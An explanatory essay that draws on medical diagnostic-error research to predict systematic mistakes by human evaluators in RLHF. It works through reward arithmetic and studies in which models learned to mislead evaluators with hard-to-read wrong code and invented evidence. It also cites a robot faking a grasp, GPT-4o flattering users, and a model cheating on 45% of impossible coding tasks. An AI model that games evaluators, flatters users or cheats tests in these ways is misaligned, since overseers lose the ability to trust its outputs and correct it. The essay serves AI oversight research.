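# What research on diagnostic error predicts about systematic mistakes by human evaluators of AI

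## How evaluators shape AI systems and how medicine measures expert error

Evaluators are people who rate, compare or check what an AI system produces. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use evaluators' judgements to train models and to test finished ones. An evaluator's mistake can therefore end up in the model or hide the model's defects from the people who release it.

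Medicine has studied this kind of problem for much longer. A radiologist looking for a tumour and an evaluator looking for a bug in a program both inspect complicated material, often in a hurry, for something that may not be there. A biopsy or the course of the illness often shows later whether the radiologist was right, and researchers have spent decades comparing clinicians' judgements with such evidence. Their findings yield predictions about evaluators, but only experiments on evaluators can show whether those predictions hold, and there are far fewer of these experiments than studies of clinicians.

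### From a rating to a trained model

Human judgement shapes language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers take a model trained only to continue text and train it on example answers so that it responds to questions. Second, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator marks which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answer evaluators will prefer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version.

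The reward model's arithmetic is simple. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, each answer receives a score *r*, and the scores have to reproduce the evaluators' choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the formula gives a 73% chance that an evaluator prefers A. A two-point lead gives 88%. Training infers the scores from evaluators' choices, so if they choose A in 70% of comparisons, the reward model scores A about 0.85 points higher. The formula has no term for whether A is actually better. Much of the evaluator's own uncertainty is also lost before training. Interfaces often offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that even early work with an eight-point scale reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model.

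A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes one-stage variants, most notably direct preference optimisation, that adjust the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods still learn from the evaluators' choices. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies keep updating the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward models rather than running the three steps once, so a habit among evaluators can influence the system more than once.

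### Where people still judge AI

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the comparisons used to train the latest models came from people, and models used as judges may have their own biases.

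People still do this work, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, lists choosing between outputs, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour) as jobs for workers hired through data platforms. In the typical arrangement Lambert describes, the buyer and the vendor agree on a long document of instructions and corner cases, evaluators deliver comparisons in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

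Other evaluators are professionals judging work in their own field. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on real occupational tasks, experts ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts had to justify their choices in detail. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reports that the San Francisco company Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, at an advertised average of $86 an hour, for tasks such as grading a model's financial memo or legal brief against a detailed rubric.

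A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an output, often written for one particular task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) presents rubrics as a way to address a weakness of ordinary RLHF, which produces a single score without showing which qualities earned it. Experts sometimes write the rubrics. *ARISE-RL* (2026) used six specialists, three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing. Each criterion they wrote had to be a single assertion that someone could verify on its own, with an explicit condition for passing. A language model often does the grading, so a person's mistakes occur in writing the rubric instead, and a criterion the specialist forgets goes unchecked in every output.

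Researchers also use human judgments to check automated graders. *MKA* (2026) compared its grader with human evaluators, criterion by criterion, on 50 professional tasks and found that they agreed 96.2% of the time. High agreement is evidence that the grader is accurate only to the extent that the evaluators were right, because a grader that repeats a mistake they all make is still counted as agreeing with them.

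The newest job for evaluators is auditing agents, which are models that do long tasks, such as writing software, largely by themselves. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects automated filters to flag suspicious actions and people to confirm them before anyone takes a major step in response. The auditors may often be reviewing code they have never seen before.

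### What medicine counts as an error

In 2015 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined diagnostic error as the failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate it to the patient. The field has been slow to settle on one definition, and *Current State of Diagnostic Safety* (Khan, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2024), a review for a US health agency, lists several. Two of them differ on a point that matters for evaluators. Graber and colleagues judge a diagnosis by the more definitive information that emerges later, while Singh and colleagues count only missed opportunities, where the evidence available at the time would have supported a correct or timely diagnosis.

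An evaluator might approve a program whose bug appears only on hardware the evaluator can't access. The rating is wrong, and a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. But more care would not have helped, because the evaluator had no opportunity to find the bug. Remedies aimed at the evaluator can prevent only the errors that Singh and colleagues count, which are those involving a missed opportunity.

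The usual estimate is that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Khan and colleagues give this figure, and *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. That is roughly 12 million errors, about half of them potentially harmful. In hospitals, about 0.7% of patients are harmed by a diagnostic error. The two percentages are not comparable because the outpatient figure includes errors that did no harm. The outpatient estimate also combines several observational studies, in a field where methods and definitions vary. Neither figure is a rate of error per diagnosis, so neither can be used to estimate how often evaluators are wrong. More detailed medical research on when and why experts err does apply to evaluators.

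Researchers measure diagnostic error in four main ways. The first is record review, in which clinicians search patients' files for missed chances to make the right diagnosis. They increasingly use "e-triggers", algorithms that search electronic records for warning signs, such as an unplanned hospital admission soon after a clinic visit. Record review examines real practice, but it reveals little about what the clinician was thinking because, as Yen and colleagues point out, records capture bias, workload and team communication poorly. Reviewers who know the patient's outcome may also find the error more obvious than it was at the time.

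Inserted test cases avoid some of these problems. Researchers slip a case with a known answer into clinicians' ordinary work, so that they treat it like any other. Companies that collect ratings similarly hide questions with known answers among the real ones. The method requires convincing cases and finds few errors per hour of work.

Written cases give researchers more control. Two groups of doctors receive the same description of a patient except for one detail, such as a colleague's suggested diagnosis, so any difference in their answers must come from that detail or from chance. But somebody else has already done part of the diagnostic work by deciding which symptoms to write down.

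In a reader study, clinicians called readers all judge the same set of images or cases, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the truth, such as a biopsy. Researchers usually include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, because otherwise thousands of cases would produce only a handful of errors. This makes the study more practical to run but less realistic. Most experiments on AI evaluators resemble reader studies or written cases, and they have the same advantage and drawback.

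### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A judge looking for a fault can miss one that is present or report one that is absent, which is called a false alarm. A judge can avoid all misses by reporting a fault every time, but only by raising a false alarm whenever there is no fault. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with radar operators, therefore describes a judge with two numbers.

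It supposes that every output leaves the judge with some impression of how faulty it is. Faulty outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The sensitivity index, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the point above which the judge reports a fault, measured from midway between the curves. If *H* is the share of faulty outputs that the judge reports, *F* the share of sound outputs that the judge wrongly reports, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

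d′ = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose three evaluators each check 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs.

| Evaluator | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 31 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 31 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben and Carla miss the same number of faults for different reasons. Ben can tell faulty from sound as well as Ana can, but he wants more evidence before he speaks up, and an instruction to report anything doubtful would bring him level with her. The same instruction would merely swap Carla's misses for false alarms. She needs more knowledge, more time or a better tool. A study that reports only misses cannot tell the two apart, which is a reason to be wary of any remedy whose supporters count only the faults it caught. (Doctors use the word "sensitivity" for *H* alone, which is not the same thing as d′.)

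### Random and systematic error

Errors also differ in whether combining many ratings reduces them. Suppose evaluators compare two legal memos, one of them clearly better, and each evaluator makes a random error 30% of the time, picking the worse memo through tiredness or a slip of the mouse. If nine people judge independently and the majority decides, the result is wrong about 10% of the time. With 25 people, it is wrong less than 2% of the time.

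Now suppose the worse memo cites an impressive court decision that does not exist. Few evaluators look it up, and 70% prefer that memo. This is systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. The majority of a group of nine evaluators is now wrong about 90% of the time, and adding evaluators makes a wrong majority more likely.

A reward model treats both situations the same way. With the random slips, 70% of comparisons favour the better memo, and the model learns a lead of 0.85 points for it. The errors shrink the gap, but the better memo still scores higher. With the invented case, the model learns a lead of 0.85 points for the worse memo. More data will make that estimate more precise but won't correct it. Training can also increase the error, because it depends on something the AI system being trained can learn to produce.

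### How far the comparison holds

The tasks of a reader and an evaluator line up roughly as follows.

| Medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Image or patient's case | Output: text, code or an agent's actions |
| Disease | Fault |
| Biopsy or later outcome | Reference answer or full set of software tests |
| Reader | Evaluator |
| Second reader | Second evaluator |

The fit is best when an evaluator checks one output for a definite fault, as in a code audit. It is looser for the comparisons used in RLHF, because an evaluator choosing between two answers doesn't report faults and so has no threshold for reporting them. If exactly one answer is faulty, d′ still predicts how often an evaluator will choose correctly, which is about 92% of the time for Ana and 76% for Carla. But often both answers are faulty or neither is. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative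 shown and may not be correct.

Much of what evaluators judge is a matter of taste. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style, and no test can settle whether a tone is warm in the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Two evaluators can disagree about tone without either being mistaken. Medical research on error is therefore useful only where an output has a quality that someone could in principle establish.

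AISI describes a problem it calls "systematic human error". A model produces text, code or actions whose true quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time. One or more people express preferences about these outputs, with or without stating their confidence, and developers use the preferences to train the model. These people have limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI asks how developers can still train a model whose outputs are good. It treats this as a design problem, in which the judges will err and the task is to find the arrangement of judges, rules and tools that limits the effect of their errors the most. Its candidates include weighting ratings by confidence, pooling them, letting evaluators confer, and giving them more time or AI assistants. Medicine has tried versions of several of these.

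AISI's statement also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the evaluators and any AI assistant advising them, which strains the comparison with medicine. Research on scalable oversight develops methods meant to let people judge the outputs of models more capable than they are. A radiologist who has overlooked a tumour can often see it once a colleague points to it, whereas AISI's example is a person who reads a program and cannot tell whether it will run. For that program the evaluator's d′ is close to zero, so lowering the criterion would reduce the miss rate only by raising the false-alarm rate about as much. The medical findings should therefore apply more reliably to faults that evaluators would recognise if they looked in the right place than to faults they would not recognise even then.

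## Why training magnifies some evaluator errors and not others

Training on ratings in effect repeatedly selects the outputs that evaluators rate highly. The traits that earned those ratings become more common, whether they made the outputs better or evaluators mistakenly thought they did. Simple arithmetic shows which mistakes this selection magnifies and why collecting more ratings often doesn't prevent it.

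### Picking the best of 100

Write a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = q + s + e

Here q is the output's quality, s is the systematic error, which is the same for every evaluator, and e is the random error, which is new with every rating. Assume that the three are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose a developer uses "best-of-N" selection, generating 100 outputs, collecting one rating for each and keeping the highest-rated one. RLHF adjusts the model gradually instead of picking single winners, but it pushes towards high ratings in much the same way.

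Each rating is the sum of three independent parts with a variance of 1 each: the output's true quality, systematic error and luck. Variances of independent quantities add, so the ratings have a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating averages 2.51 × 1.73 = 4.34 above the mean. Each part supplies a third of the variance and therefore a third of that lead. On average, the winner is 1.45 better than an average output, and its rating gains another 1.45 from systematic error and 1.45 from luck.

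If the developer averages 25 evaluators' ratings of each output, the variance of e falls to 1/25. In general, a part with variance v gains 2.51 × v / √(total variance).

| | One evaluator | 25 evaluators | One evaluator, no systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's rating | 4.34 | 3.58 | 3.55 |
| Quality (q) | 1.45 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Systematic error (s) | 1.45 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Random error (e) | 1.45 | 0.07 | 1.77 |
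| Winner's average rating from new evaluators | 2.90 | 3.51 | 1.77 |

Adding 24 evaluators improves quality by about a fifth. It increases the systematic error by exactly as much, because all 25 ratings contain that error in full and averaging them leaves less noise to obscure it. An infinite panel would raise both figures only to 1.77. A developer who could remove s would reach a quality of 1.77 with a single evaluator.

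The bottom row shows that testing a model with fresh ratings can miss much of the error. When one evaluator selects the winner, new evaluators rate it 2.90, well below the original 4.34, which suggests that luck played a part. When 25 evaluators select the winner, the new rating is 3.51 against an original 3.58, so the fresh ratings seem to confirm the improvement even though half of it is still error.

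### When quality stops rising

Quality did rise in every column, though. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows more generally that harder selection keeps producing better outputs if the error is independent of quality and large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.)

Quality can have a ceiling. A program either works or it doesn't, so once nearly all the candidates work, selecting among them no longer improves quality. The candidates can still differ in how impressive they look, so any further rise in ratings comes from s. The same thing happens when a task is beyond the model and every candidate is equally bad.

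Heavy-tailed errors, which are rare but enormous, do more damage. Suppose that ratings track quality perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains something, such as an invented statistic, that adds 10 points to its rating whatever its quality. The top-rated output of 100 is then, on average, 2.27 points above the mean in quality. The top-rated output of 1,000 is only 1.37 points above it, because the larger batch usually contains at least one output with the error, which then gets the highest rating. Meanwhile, the average top rating rises from about 3.2 to 7.7. If errors follow a true power law, there is always a rarer and larger one to find. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the gap between any measure and its goal. When the gap follows a bell curve, optimizing the measure weakens its relationship with the goal only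 slowly. When the gap follows a power law, the two can become negatively related, and then it is better to stop optimizing.

The main result of *Catastrophic Goodhart* is that RLHF's usual safeguard, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, doesn't reliably prevent this, although the reward models it examined did not have heavy tails. The paper suggests that quality instead fell as training continued in earlier experiments because error and quality are related. In one example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for middling outputs and absent for the rest. The highest ratings then go to middling outputs that evaluators have overrated, so quality stops rising however hard the developer selects for high ratings.

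### Filtering out the errors people can see

Many faults are either present or absent, and a developer may discard whatever evaluators reject. Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct, 25% are obviously wrong and 5% are subtly wrong. Evaluators approve 95% of the correct ones, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the subtly wrong ones. The developer trains the model on the approved outputs, and the new model produces the three kinds in the same proportions as its training data. The evaluators then filter its outputs with the same approval rates.

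| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
| Obviously wrong | 25% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Subtly wrong | 5% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Subtle errors as a share of all errors | 17% | 62% | 93% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators would approve | 22% | 53% | 75% |

Training cuts total errors from 30% to about 5%, which most developers would welcome, but nearly all the remaining errors are subtle. The evaluators' miss rate rises from 22% to 75%, even though they are as skilled as before, because training has removed the errors they were good at catching. A miss rate measured on the original model is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on the final one.

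Subtle errors stay at around 5% of all outputs throughout. The filter concentrates them among the errors without making them much more frequent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training does make a fault more frequent. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. For any fault that an output either has or lacks, their result comes to

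change in the fault's share = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / w

where p is the share of outputs that had the fault before training, w₁ and w₀ are the average weights that training gives to outputs with and without it, and w is the average weight of all outputs. In RLHF the weight grows exponentially with the reward. In the filter it is just the approval rate, so the formula can be checked against the table. In the first round evaluators approve 80% of the subtly wrong outputs and 73% of everything else, and subtle errors spread slightly. By the second round they approve 92% of everything else, and subtle errors recede. A fault that evaluators overlook does well against bad alternatives and worse against good ones.

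Training of this kind can only amplify a fault the model already shows occasionally, because the factor p(1 − p) is zero if the model never shows it. Under strong pressure, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can make sycophancy spread even if sycophantic answers score worse on average. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, gaps in the reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from increasing, but a developer must already know which fault to penalise to use it.

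### Three tests of an exploitable error

The two examples suggest three tests for whether training can magnify a systematic error:

1. The error depends on features of the output that a model can learn to produce.
2. Evaluators share it.
3. Nothing later corrects it.

Some evaluator errors are responses to features the model produces, such as length, a confident tone and impressive citations. Many others are unrelated to the output's features. An evaluator may rate too harshly before lunch, but the model has no influence over when the evaluator reads its answer. Nor does it influence which answer appears on the left, where some evaluators prefer it, if the interface shuffles the answers.

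Evaluator errors that follow a simple pattern are probably the most dangerous. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. If good behaviour is the simplest explanation of the ratings, a model might learn it despite scattered mistakes, and strong models trained on weaker models' labels do avoid some of the weaker models' errors. Sycophancy is harder to avoid, because "agree with the user" is also a simple rule that predicts many ratings. In a small test with simulated feedback, Harris and colleagues rewarded a model for accepting users' wrong sums. Ordinary training left it at 52% accuracy, about where it had started. When the training prompts described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the final prompt described a strict evaluator, accuracy averaged 74%, although three of the nine runs failed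 to improve.

Errors that evaluators share matter more than one person's quirks, such as a fondness for semicolons, because averaging removes the quirks. In real data, private and shared errors are harder to separate. Evaluators who contradict themselves can share a bias, though one would expect them to contribute mostly noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent evaluators from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Noise would largely have cancelled out, so these evaluators must have been leaning in a common direction. Most judgements of harm have no reference standard, so the result can't show which majority was right.

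Later correction has to target the particular error. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained agents that operate a computer's desktop, using a second AI model to judge from a screenshot whether each task was complete. They measured on separate tasks how often this judge wrongly approved or wrongly rejected the result, then adjusted the rewards accordingly. The adjusted rewards raised the success rate by 5.1 percentage points more than the raw ones. But the adjustment depends on the error rates staying fixed, and in the filtering example the miss rate more than tripled. It also applies the same shift and scaling to every verdict, so a failure the judge approves still earns more than a success it rejects. Correcting an exploitable error would take information that the evaluator lacked, such as a full set of software tests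 or a user's report that the program crashed.

### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to show directly that RLHF can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

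The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned to imitate earlier judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other had learned from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first observed how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the official set. Passing these tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than correctness did (0.49).

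Then 35 experienced readers recruited online judged the answers, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
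|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues call the figures in the last row false positive rates because the evaluator says "correct", but for someone looking for faults they are miss rates. They come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't be the result of the model failing on different questions. In the task-specific version, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

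Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Nor was the increase limited to a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the version. After training, evaluators more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer to a question was right, and more often said they were 75% sure that a wrong program was right. However, the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting uncertainty, so these figures are an imperfect measure of what they believed.

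After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read, so the students relied on running tests. The programs also contained fewer of the lines that students checked first for crashes. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test its evaluator wrote. Evaluators share the error of relying on a few simple tests, its effect depends on the program, and nothing in this training process corrected it. Training also made wrong answers to reading questions more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing.

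As a control, Wen and colleagues used the same method to train models on true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and evaluators' miss rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger rise.

### How far the result can be trusted

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found unreported problems in the original paper's code. During training, the software cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its length. They estimate that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score arguments only on how they sounded. In their rerun, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

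They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The arithmetic above helps explain the difference. A model that can't see the passage has almost no way to improve q, so training can improve only its persuasiveness.

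An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes the original researchers' reply. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest companies, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. This is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in the study did have the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate.

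The critique also has limits. Chandna and colleagues recruited no evaluators, reran only one of the three versions, and explored the programming task only briefly. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The software had cut about a third of its programming prompts, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but in the earlier version of the critique they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger one. It shows that once a reward contains a habit of the evaluators, people can miss errors in the resulting programs even when they write their own tests, but because the original researchers wrote that habit into the reward by hand, it doesn't show that a model would have learned it from ordinary ratings.

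*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results from a newer experiment. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than four in five. All four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked became more common on a test called Marketplace. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) by about 4% each.

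### A robot hand and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case. In this early version of RLHF, developed with DeepMind, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better behaviour. The method worked well on some tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices. But another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

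Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, attribute this to the single viewpoint. Everyone watching through that camera had the same trouble judging depth, so a hundred more evaluators would have been fooled too. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This improved what evaluators could see without changing how many there were, an approach that follows from the best-of-100 example.

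In April 2025 something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to its model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It presents this as an early assessment, and nobody has published a test that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

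The failure of the checks is better documented. OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy before release. It tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. But users who enjoy flattery when they give a thumbs-up will also enjoy it in a trial, so the trial repeated the error it needed to catch. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

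This feedback came from ordinary users, and Chandna and colleagues stress that it differs from the feedback of paid evaluators, whom a developer can train and instruct. The rollback is good evidence that a company's checks can share the bias of its training signal, but weaker evidence of how often paid evaluators reward flattery.

### Diseases do not adapt to their readers

The main objection to using medicine as a guide is that a trained model's outputs depend on what evaluators tend to overlook, whereas a tumour's appearance is unaffected by what radiologists miss. When researchers measure how often radiologists miss a certain kind of tumour, they can expect roughly the same rate next year. A measurement of how often evaluators miss a certain kind of error may be out of date after one round of training.

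Medicine has a partial equivalent. Regular screening removes the tumours that readers can see, so a growing share of those that remain are the kind readers miss, much as in the filtering example. Some infections also adapt to a test. For example, certain malaria parasites have lost the protein that common rapid tests detect, and treating only people who test positive helps these parasites spread. But these cases are exceptions, and such adaptation takes years, whereas a developer can train a model in days or weeks.

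The objection holds for error rates. A miss rate from radiology, or even from last year's evaluators, can't be applied to a model that has since trained on evaluators' judgements. The objection is weaker against findings about why people err. If radiologists tend to stop searching after finding one abnormality, the reason lies in human attention, and evaluators have the same kind of attention. Training can exploit only weaknesses that exist, and research on diagnostic error has documented many of them. Adaptation makes this research more useful in one respect, because a weakness that causes few errors today could cause many once a model has trained on the judgements of evaluators who have it.

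In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do safety research while people review the results. They argue that training an agent for approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. They also expect agents to make mistakes unlike those people make. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

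The comparison with medicine is harder to apply to errors of this second kind. Readers learn what to look for from past cases, and a catalogue of human mistakes would not have included the file name. Evaluators have to learn about these errors from experience with AI outputs, and that experience will go out of date as models change.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields of science recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. They worry that a wrong verdict on a dangerous model could lead to its release before anything exposed the mistake. Their argument is a forecast, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They report that Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, but such cheating is often obvious.

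The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues is some evidence that optimisation doesn't automatically favour hidden errors. When the model had the full passage, its answers improved even though its reward still came from an imperfect imitation of human preferences. Much depends on whether the model can answer correctly and whether being right earns a better rating than seeming right.

Adaptation also changes how researchers need to test a remedy. In medicine, they can try a checklist on a fixed set of cases, count the misses and expect the benefit to last. If evaluators of programs started writing ten tests instead of two or three, they would catch more bugs at first, but a model trained on their new verdicts might learn to write buggy programs that pass all ten. To find out, researchers would have to train a model with the remedy in place and then measure how many of its errors evaluators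 miss.

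## Settling on the first plausible answer

An evaluator who runs two simple tests on a program, sees them pass and approves it may have stopped looking too early. Doctors do the same when they name a disease after the first few symptoms and give the rest little attention. Medical researchers call this premature closure and usually discuss it alongside anchoring and confirmation bias. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, define anchoring as relying too heavily on salient features of the first piece of information and adjusting too little when more arrives. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and play down evidence against it. Premature closure is accepting a conclusion before fully verifying it.

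The three errors can be steps in one process. An early clue suggests a hypothesis, the judge becomes confident in it, and the judge then pays less attention to later evidence or reads it as more favourable to the hypothesis. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* places anchoring at the start of this process, when people first take in and weigh information. Even an irrelevant anchor, such as a random number, can shift an estimate. In medicine the anchor is more often a triage nurse's note, a preliminary test result or another doctor's first impression.

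### An early clue and a shorter look

Researchers had mostly inferred premature closure from its results. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it by measuring how long students spent on a case. Students should spend less time on the rest of the case if a misleading clue makes them settle early, and more if it makes them consider two competing diagnoses.

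Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. A striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease appeared at the beginning of one version of each case, at the end of another, and not at all in a third. Each student saw four cases in each version. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis of the liver had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, and wrong answers such as recurrent prostate cancer showed that a student had been misled by this detail. The patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens so the researchers could time each part.

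| | No distracting feature | Feature at the end | Feature at the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| Diagnoses that followed the distraction | 13% | 30% | 33% |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

An early distraction cut reading time by 11%. The students read both the history, which contained the clue, and the physical examination faster, as you would expect if they had already decided on a diagnosis. A late distraction didn't reliably change reading time, perhaps because little of the case was left to skip.

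The evidence for the whole process is weaker than the evidence that distractions cause errors. The difference in accuracy between early and late distractions was not statistically significant. The students never rated their confidence, so its role is an inference. Al Essa and colleagues also accept that the students may have been reading on for confirmation. The students were also told to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that the first impression is often correct, which may have encouraged the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

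### Anchoring in hospital records

Doctors also appear to anchor when treating real patients, where more is at stake than in the written cases given to students. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and about 4% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

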